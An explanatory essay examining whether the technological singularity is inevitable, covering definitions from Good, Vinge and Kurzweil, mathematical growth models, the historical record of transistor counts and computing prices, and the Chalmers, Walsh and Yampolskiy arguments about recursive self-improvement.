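# Is the technological singularity inevitable? Accelerating computing power and the evidence on convergence

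## What is the technological singularity, and what would make it inevitable?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow or control. In most versions of the idea, the main cause is machines that improve machines. Some writers argue that growing computing power makes the singularity inevitable. Others answer that technology keeps splitting into specialised forms rather than merging into one general intelligence. Much of the disagreement arises because "singularity" and "inevitable" each have several meanings, and people often defend one meaning while their opponents attack another.

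### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" was applied to technology before the debate about AI began. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in his memorial essay *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled talking with von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not explain how a singularity would come about.

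In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

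Whether such a loop keeps growing depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit he founded to study advanced AI, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more of similar size, one initial improvement results in about ten, including itself, before the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

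Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the term "singularity" in a 1983 magazine article. His best-known account of it is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He meant a point "where our models must be discarded" because we can no longer predict what comes next. People forecast the future by assuming that minds like theirs will shape it, and that assumption fails once something smarter shapes it instead. Yudkowsky illustrated this by noting that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play chess at its level. Vinge also expected progress to speed up enormously, but that is a separate claim from the limit on prediction.

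The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean an era of very rapid change, which he places around 2045. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and described one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point. His description is much closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Good's.

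*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term and treats these three as the main groups. They are easy to confuse because their modest versions support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, smarter-than-human machines become more plausible, and so does a future that is hard to foresee. Yudkowsky pointed out that the bold versions contradict one another. Someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is making the sort of prediction that Vinge thought impossible. The forecaster also assumes that the smarter machines leave the pace of the trend unchanged, which contradicts Good.

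### Chips and Moore's law

A few hardware terms recur in the argument. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose chip that runs any program reasonably well. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a more specialised chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers designed it for drawing images, but it also suits AI. "Compute" means the amount of calculation that somebody uses or has available, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

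Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to every two years. The law describes an industry trend, not a law of physics, and it counts transistors, which is not the same as measuring speed, let alone intelligence.

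### Three shapes of growth

Suppose a quantity x, such as the amount of calculation a dollar buys, starts at 1 and first doubles after two years. Its growth after that depends on the rule linking its rate of change, dx/dt, to its current size.

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx. The percentage growth rate k is constant, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If x doubles every two years, k is about 0.35 per year, and x grows 1,024-fold in 20 years and about a million-fold in 40.

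An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, K, and is often modeled by dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K). When x is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, that term shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. In an example from Sandberg, x is knowledge. If nature holds a finite stock of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find and makes the next one harder.

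Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), where ε (epsilon) is any number above zero. The percentage growth rate itself rises as x rises. The easiest case is ε = 1, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into four years, so the formula reaches infinity at year four.

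In general, the singular date is t = 1/(εkx₀^ε), where x₀ is the starting value. In the example, ε and x₀ are both 1 and k is 0.25, which again gives four years. The formula is the total time x takes to reach infinity, found by dividing each small step dx by the growth rate at that point and adding up the results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, uses this sum as the test for any growth rule, because the curve has a singular date exactly when the sum is finite.

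With a gentler ε of 0.1, and with the ceiling of the S-curve set at 1,000, the three rules compare as follows.

| Years | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 59 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | about 65,000 |
| 30 | about 33,000 | 970 | infinite since year 29.9 |

At year ten, the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data, so five doublings in a row are poor evidence that growth has no ceiling.

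Hyperbolic growth can also be hard to detect. Lowering ε to 0.01 moves the singular date out to about year 290, and ten doublings then take 19.4 years instead of 20. A record of those two decades would barely distinguish a curve that reaches infinity from one that never does, so a singular date derived from it would depend on a very small, poorly measured number.

Hyperbolas do appear in real data. Sandberg reports that several researchers fitted one to the size of the human population, with good results until about 1970, after which the population fell below the curve. Modellers expect this kind of departure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. Some limit that the equation leaves out prevents that, though the equation may describe a long period of dramatic growth before the limit takes effect.

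A technological singularity does not require a mathematical one. Sandberg complains that the shared word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge (2005) explained in a conference talk that he had borrowed the term by analogy. A singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite, and in physics it is a place where the rules change.

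### Why an exponential trend contains no singular date

The test can be applied to the exponential. Each doubling takes two years, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely many years, and x is finite on every date.

The curve also has no special point at any finite time. In our example, x grows 32-fold every ten years, whether those years begin in year 0 or year 200. To an observer at any moment, the past seems flat and the future seems to shoot upwards. The apparent bend is an effect of the graph's scale, and it moves when the scale changes.

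Growth can outpace every exponential without producing a singularity in the mathematical sense, where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example dx/dt = x log x. Starting from 2, with time in suitable units, x passes 6 at time 1, 167 at time 2 and a million at time 3, but it is finite at every later time.

Predicting a date from exponential growth in computing power requires a separate assumption about the threshold, usually the point at which a computer matches the human brain, and the date's accuracy depends on that assumption. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a workshop held the year before, where a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people assumed, in which case, Vinge noted, computers might fall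 short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes 20 years and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes 66, so the same trend gives dates 46 years apart.

Computers as powerful as the brain would not by themselves make the singularity inevitable, because somebody would still have to write the software. In his 2005 talk, Vinge considered the possibility that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in what computers can do.

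### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Vinge's writings contain three separate claims that readers tend to hear as one.

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. His argument requires the hardware trend to continue, and it requires a reason to think that better hardware would lead to such intelligence. Vinge wrote that if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware improvement would level off and the runaway would never start.

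By 2005 Vinge was describing the singularity as "not at all a sure thing", but as the most likely scenario that did not involve a catastrophe. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of five or six scenarios may have a probability of 30%, and Vinge had set the catastrophes aside before comparing the rest. Calling the singularity "very probable" would require a numerical estimate and evidence to support it.

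Vinge also claimed in the 1993 essay that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought competition would defeat any ban, even if every government feared the result. This claim is conditional, so a person can accept the whole argument about competition and still believe that no machine will ever outthink its makers. A person can also think a treaty could prevent a singularity, yet put the odds of one at 95% because they expect nobody to sign.

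Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others. A chart of transistor counts, for example, bears on the argument from trends but hardly at all on whether governments could agree to stop. A singularity is inevitable in the full sense only if it is possible and no natural or political obstacle could prevent it.

### Convergence and diversification

The opposing camp bases its argument on variety, so it needs a way to tell whether variety is rising or falling. Convergence is a fall, and diversification a rise, in the variety of designs in use for a given thing over a given period.

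Whether processor designs appear to have converged can depend on the measure. Suppose ten designs each have a tenth of the market, and ten years later all ten are still on sale, but one has 91% of the market and the others have 1% each. The number of designs is unchanged, but weighting them by use shows near-total convergence. One common weighted measure, 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, falls from 10 to about 1.2. The count measures what is available to buyers, while the weighted figure is closer to what people actually run.

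What is said to be converging matters at least as much. Chip designs, programming languages, AI models and the companies that make any of these can each converge while others diversify. For example, chip makers would converge if ten shrank to one, but chip designs would diversify if the survivor sold more kinds of chip than the ten ever did. In AI, a single model that translates, writes programs and plays chess might replace three specialised ones. Models would then have converged, although AI would still perform the same number of tasks.

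## How is a singularity supposed to follow from faster computers?

People who expect faster computers to bring about a singularity take different routes to that conclusion. Five premises cover most of them.

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially, so that the same money buys more and more of it.
2. It reaches the level of the human brain.
3. People find software that uses this power to think about as well as a person does.
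4. The resulting machine minds run faster than human ones, or in much larger numbers, and so get more research done.
5. Their research speeds up the growth of computing power or of machine intelligence, so that each advance arrives sooner than the last.

Charts of past computers can support the claims about hardware, but they cannot show that the software will follow. The runaway comes from a loop in which the machines do research that speeds up further progress.

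### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In Kurzweil's version, the loop has been running since long before any machine could think. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the tools of one stage to build the next. For example, engineers design chips on computers, so better chips help them make better chips. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up its progress further.

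Kurzweil accepts that progress with any one method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But he argues that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. By his count, computing had gone through five methods by 2001: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

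Suppose each method increases computing power a thousandfold over 20 years and then levels off. As long as a successor is ready each time a method levels off, computing power keeps doubling every two years. If one successor arrives 20 years late, the thousandfold increase is spread over 40 years, and the doubling time for that period averages four years.

To show that the chain had held, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, because the growth rate was growing exponentially too. Such a curve is still finite at every date, and Kurzweil acknowledged that growth would only seem infinite to the people living through it.

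His essay includes a small model. Computing power, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = kW, and W grows exponentially. To get the double exponential, he adds spending on computing, which he assumes also grows exponentially. The faster-than-exponential growth therefore comes from rising spending, and if spending levelled off, the model would return to an ordinary exponential.

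Even ordinary exponential growth depends on computing power (V) being proportional to knowledge (W). Kurzweil considered this assumption conservative, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But suppose computing power grew only as the square root of knowledge, so that people had to know four times as much to build a computer twice as powerful. Under the same equations, computing power would then grow linearly with a constant budget and exponentially with an exponentially growing one. A century of exponential growth could therefore have come from a strong feedback loop between knowledge and computing power, or from a much weaker loop combined with exponentially growing spending.

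### The brain estimate and the dates

To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much calculation a human brain does. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

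*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) put the human brain's computing power at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. It listed three ways to reach this range: counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that processes sound. However, Hutter took the range from Kurzweil's 2005 book, so it is not an independent check on that book's figures. Counting synapses also assumes that each one performs a single simple calculation at a time, and Vinge noted in his essay that this may greatly understate what neurons do.

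Kurzweil replied that even a large error would move his dates by only a few years. This is true if the doubling time is short. At one doubling a year, an estimate a thousand times too low makes the predicted date ten years too early.

Kurzweil called hardware with the brain's capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, with robots the size of blood cells doing the scanning from inside by about 2030. He was confident that a machine that reached the human level would necessarily far surpass it, because machines calculate faster than people, remember more and can copy a skill from one to another in seconds.

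*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two best-known predictions, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. It also says he believes his law proves the singularity inevitable.

Kurzweil still holds to both dates. In a Science Friday radio interview about his 2024 book, he kept 2029 as the year when an AI passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and added that it would probably happen sooner. He said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction". TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him from a podcast as still expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2029, a forecast he first made in 1999. He was still standing by his forecasts on 24 September 2026, according to itmania.hu's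 Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

The predicted dates have changed less than the events attached to them. The year 2029 has been given both for passing a conversation test and for doing everything a person can do, which is much harder. The merger predicted for 2045 multiplies human intelligence a billionfold in the quotation above, but up to a millionfold in the Hungarian report. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compared superhuman AI to fusion power, as something that is 20 years away. The comparison doesn't fit Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, which was 30 years away when he made it and is now three years away. People will soon be able to check that prediction if they agree on which version to use.

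His description of the trend has changed more than his dates. In 2001 he stressed that his 49 machines did not lie on the straight line that ordinary exponential growth makes on a logarithmic graph. On Science Friday he described the record, by then 81 years long, as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means exponential growth at a constant rate rather than an accelerating one.

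### Can the curve be extended?

If every method of computing follows an S-curve, the whole chain of methods might follow one too. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, is known for this objection. He argued that growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve, and he saw no reason to exempt technology as a whole. In the earlier example, the first method might improve computers a thousandfold, the next a hundredfold and the one after that tenfold. Progress would then level off even though each new method successfully replaced the last.

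Kurzweil had considered the comparison with rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He answered that technology mostly draws on its own growing stock of tools and knowledge, and that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. So he and Modis both accept that there is a ceiling but disagree about how high it is. The data on past computers do not settle this, since an S-curve and an exponential look alike early on. The four successful handovers show that a successor can arrive in time, but not that the next one will. A ceiling far above the human brain would still allow a singularity in Good's sense or Vinge's.

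Kurzweil also traces acceleration over a much longer period. In his account, the major steps in history have come at shorter and shorter intervals, from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion and *Homo sapiens* to the wheel and the World Wide Web. Hutter, who takes the singularity seriously, cautioned readers about how Kurzweil selects the data for his plots, a point he credited to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.

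The selection of events could create the pattern. Suppose somebody who knows more about recent times lists one important event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500 years ago, one from 250, one from 125 and so on. The gaps between the events are 500, 250 and 125 years, each half as long as the last, and infinitely many such gaps fit in before today. The list converges on a singularity at the date it is compiled, whatever happened in history, so a scholar using the same method in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

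The chart of 49 computers is less vulnerable, since speed and price are measurable. Kurzweil chose famous machines, which often become famous for being good for their time, but that would probably raise the whole curve more than steepen it.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technology as a whole was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress, mostly in information technology, and that the Moon landings had led to little. His list is as selective as Kurzweil's, and one could also make a long list for the years since 1956. But it does show that computing power can keep doubling while many of the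 things that matter most to people improve more slowly.

Nordmann's remarks on Moore's law are more convincing. He pointed out that the law was accurate partly because chip makers adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on meeting it. Such a trend can end when the industry stops paying for it, so it is a poor basis for calling anything inevitable.

Nordmann also objected to extending the curve from chips to other fields. In 2002, people using a brain-computer interface could send two bits per minute, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would match the speed of speech by 2020. But many different curves fit two measurements, and these measurements left out what Nordmann considered the critical limit, the great concentration users needed to send each bit. He made a similar point about medicine, where faster blood tests give doctors more data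 but do not help them interpret it. The hardware premises likewise do not establish the software premise, because rapid growth in one input helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck.

### A series that ends after four years

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave a more direct argument for a singularity, which Yudkowsky condensed into a few lines in 1996. Hutter quotes those lines and considers the argument the most compelling one.

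Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of research. At some point, machines that match human researchers take over the work, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year. After that second doubling they work four times as fast, and the third takes six months.

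| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Calendar time needed | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512× | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days |
| 20th | about 524,000× | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes |

The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years in total, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, although the argument starts from Moore's law, which is exponential. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then in a sense predict its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

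The result depends on the assumption that each doubling takes a fixed two years of *work*, whereas Moore's law concerns calendar years. Suppose each doubling needs g times as much work as the one before, because the easy improvements come first. Each doubling then takes g/2 times as long as the last, and if g is less than 2, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − g) years. That is the original four years when g = 1, eight years when g = 1.5 and 40 years when g = 1.9. At g = 2 the extra work cancels out the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no singular date. Above 2, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

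The series also assumes that every part of the work speeds up with the computers. By the twentieth doubling, the machines would have two minutes to design, manufacture and install the next generation. Suppose instead that building and testing take three months of the original two-year cycle, and that faster thinking cannot shorten that time. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, but never less than three, so again there is no date at which computing power becomes infinite. Even so, it would end up growing about a thousandfold every two and a half years, which could cause an upheaval.

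Physical limits would end the series in any case. Hutter expects improvement to stop at the best computer that can be built from a given amount of matter, but he notes that today's computers are so far from that limit that getting anywhere near it would transform the world.

As a historical precedent, he also cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another such jump could cut the doubling time to a month or a week. Two jumps are a very small sample, but they show that a growth rate can change abruptly after holding for many centuries.

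Yudkowsky's 1996 essay gave 2021 as the date of the singularity. The philosopher Chalmers reports in *The Singularity* (2010) that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay "obsolete" and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware trends.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers built a version that hardly depends on hardware trends. It has three premises.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
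2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise applies only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step.

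He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

To get beyond the human level, researchers need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thinks machine learning would qualify, since researchers could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Brain emulation might not, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a less accurate one. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who relied mainly on copying the brain. A copied brain on a fast computer would think quickly but with ordinary ability, and somebody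 would still have to find a way to make it more intelligent.

The final step is a stricter form of Good's argument. If each AI can design a successor that improves on it by at least the same percentage as it improved on its own designer, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. This assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. With a gain of 10% per generation, AI reaches 100 times the human level after 49 generations. If the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, AI never gets more than about 21% above the human level.

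Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only an ability that helps to increase itself and is connected to other abilities people care about. Programming might be such an ability, if better programmers can write programs that program even better than they do.

He lists more things that could go wrong than premises, and he uses the word "defeater" only for the last two rows of this table.

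| Obstacle | How it would prevent a singularity | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | Human intelligence is already close to the maximum | Unlikely, as evolution would have had to reach the limit only recently |
| No take-off | People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | Unlikely, given the arguments for his first two premises |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one | Perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles |
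| Weak correlation | Machines improve at programming, say, but not at science or making peace | An open question, though he expects enough correlation to make an explosion interesting |
| Situational defeaters | A disaster, or a shortage of energy or money, stops the work | He cannot rule out disasters, but expects energy to last for many generations of AI |
| Motivational defeaters | People or machines choose not to build successors, or prevent others from doing so | The most likely defeaters, though it is far from obvious that there will be any |

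Even if all three premises are true, they therefore show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is weaker than saying that it is inevitable. Hutter largely agrees. He thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, but he doesn't consider this very likely.

Chalmers thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to timing. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at somewhat over one half. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, the steps of his argument would stay the same, but the timeline would be slower.

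The argument fails if the proportionality thesis is false. The four-year series fails too, because a value of g above 2 is the same failure expressed in years of work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) criticises the hypothesis on this point, arguing that it depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the reasons for doubting them.

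### Is faster thinking better thinking?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth in their intelligence improbable. His best-known objection adapts Vinge's idea that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh argued that intelligence is much more than thinking about a problem faster or for longer. In people it also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

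In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that nobody has tried the experiment. Trainers have taught animals to use some sign language and do basic arithmetic, and a dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one. With thousands of years of training, a dog might learn to play decent chess. He compared the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up.

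The comparison with the processor works only because the speech-recognition program already exists. Extra speed lets the chip run the program fast enough, but it does not write the program. Walsh's dog is a good objection to inferring human-level AI from the growth of computing power alone, since a dog that thinks a thousand times faster still produces no physics. It is a much weaker objection to the later steps, which start with machines that can already do research as well as people, because a physicist who thinks a thousand times faster probably produces a good deal of physics.

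How much a faster mind helps a physicist depends on what the physicist is waiting for. Hutter argues that if a mind and its whole environment speed up together, nothing changes from the mind's point of view. If only the mind speeds up, he says, it has more time to think before each decision and so decides better, but it receives no more information, and there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Faster researchers would therefore learn as much as they could from each experiment and then have to wait for the next one.

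Intelligence also has no natural unit, unlike speed. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hutter gives an example in the other direction, a chess program whose strength at time t is t, where 1 means perfect play. It reaches perfection at time 1 without any explosion, but if one measures its strength as 1/(1 − t) instead, it becomes infinitely strong at time 1. A claim that intelligence will explode therefore needs a scale that people have independent reason to accept.

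Another objection, which Walsh regarded as one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Walsh pointed out that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improved systems had done nothing to improve deep learning, which human researchers had advanced with difficulty. Yampolskiy answered that a machine superior to people in every field would by definition be better at AI research too. He still called this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because nobody knows whether such further improvement is possible. Walsh was describing the systems of 2016, and what later systems contribute to AI research has to be measured.

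The two also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh noted that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains don't have to add up to a finite total, and gave the example of the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum grows without limit.

He is right about the mathematics, but the series grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each term were one generation's gain, measured in multiples of human intelligence, reaching 100 times the human level would take about 1.5 × 10^43 generations. The total has no upper limit, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion. Yampolskiy also suggested that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as the system improved, in which case the gains need not shrink. Neither he nor Walsh measured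 which of these patterns AI research follows.

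## Has computing power kept growing at an accelerating rate?

Computing power has grown enormously by every common measure, but none shows a growth rate that has kept rising. Transistors per chip still double about every two years. A single processor core improves much more slowly than it did before the mid-2000s. The price of a calculation began to fall faster around 1945 and again around 1985, then more slowly after about 2005. The compute used for the largest AI models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies have spent more on it.

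### Transistors per chip

Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4 of November 2000 had 42 million. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives the growth rate as 34% a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling about every two years. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, counts 336 billion transistors on Rubin, its main AI chip for 2026. That is 8,000 times as many as the Pentium 4 had 26 years earlier, again a doubling every two years.

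Some of this growth came from using more silicon. Rubin consists of two pieces, each nearly four times the area of a Pentium 4. By a rough calculation, the number of transistors per square millimetre has risen about a thousandfold since 2000, doubling only every 31 months.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never been valid. People usually quoted it as a doubling every 18 months, a figure Moore denied giving. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's own list of processors and found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 386 family arrived, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

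The transistor count then rose sharply, but this had little to do with better processors. In June 1998 Intel released a Celeron chip with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that had previously been on separate chips.

Tuomi also tested the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. Studies from before the early 1990s had found that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 20% to 30% a year. He converted these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but Kurzweil pointed out in a published reply that the conversion was wrong. A price that falls 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls 30% a year halves in 23. Tuomi's figures are the doubling times of something that grows by 20% or 30% a year. Even the corrected times are longer than 18 months, so his conclusion still holds for that period.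 But he also cites a fall of 41% a year for desktop computers between 1994 and 1999, which halves the price in about 16 months.

Kurzweil's broader answer was that Tuomi's own data show exponential growth, whatever the exact doubling time. This is correct over the whole period. Tuomi's first and last transistor counts give an average doubling time of 24.5 months, close to the two years Moore forecast in 1975. But within the period, doubling times lengthened before the memory moved onto the chip, so the growth rate was falling then, not rising.

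Tuomi thought the trend depended on unusual economic conditions, in which customers bought almost anything the industry could make. Those conditions failed in the mid-1980s, when manufacturers had built too many factories, prices collapsed, and Intel gave up its main memory business rather than spend $400 million on new facilities. This supports Nordmann's point that the trend lasts only as long as someone pays for it.

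The industry has also had to do more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated the number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It found that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The doubling time stayed near two years only because the number of researchers grew so much.

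An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15% more work than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed, the tenth doubling after the first would have taken about eight years instead of two. In Solomonoff's argument, ever faster machines do the research, so the same 15% increase delays the singularity only from 4 years to 4.7. Bloom and colleagues' finding is strong evidence that human research on chips yields less and less, but returns that shrink this slowly would not stop a runaway if machines could do all the work. Whether machines could also speed up the building and testing of chips is a separate question.

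### Why single cores stopped getting much faster

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors also sped up each processor core, the part of a chip that carries out one stream of instructions. This was because transistors could run faster as they shrank without using more power per unit of chip area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this relationship, known as Dennard scaling, in 1974.

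The power a transistor uses to switch is roughly proportional to C × V² × f. C is its capacitance, the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock speed, the number of times per second the circuit can switch. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former length, twice as many transistors fit into the same area.

| Change in one generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage stops falling | Voltage and clock speed both stay fixed |
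|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

In the first column, the voltage falls each generation, so each transistor uses half as much power, which exactly offsets having twice as many in the same area. If the voltage stops falling while clock speeds keep rising, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation and reaches eight times its original level after three.

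The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. The supply voltage must stay safely above that threshold, so engineers can't lower it much further without lowering the threshold too. But some current flows even when a transistor is off, and in a typical transistor of the time, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raised this leakage about tenfold. The effect depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

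Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate because the layer had become so thin. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that it had shrunk to about half a nanometre, or several atoms. He adds that supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts after falling steadily for many years.

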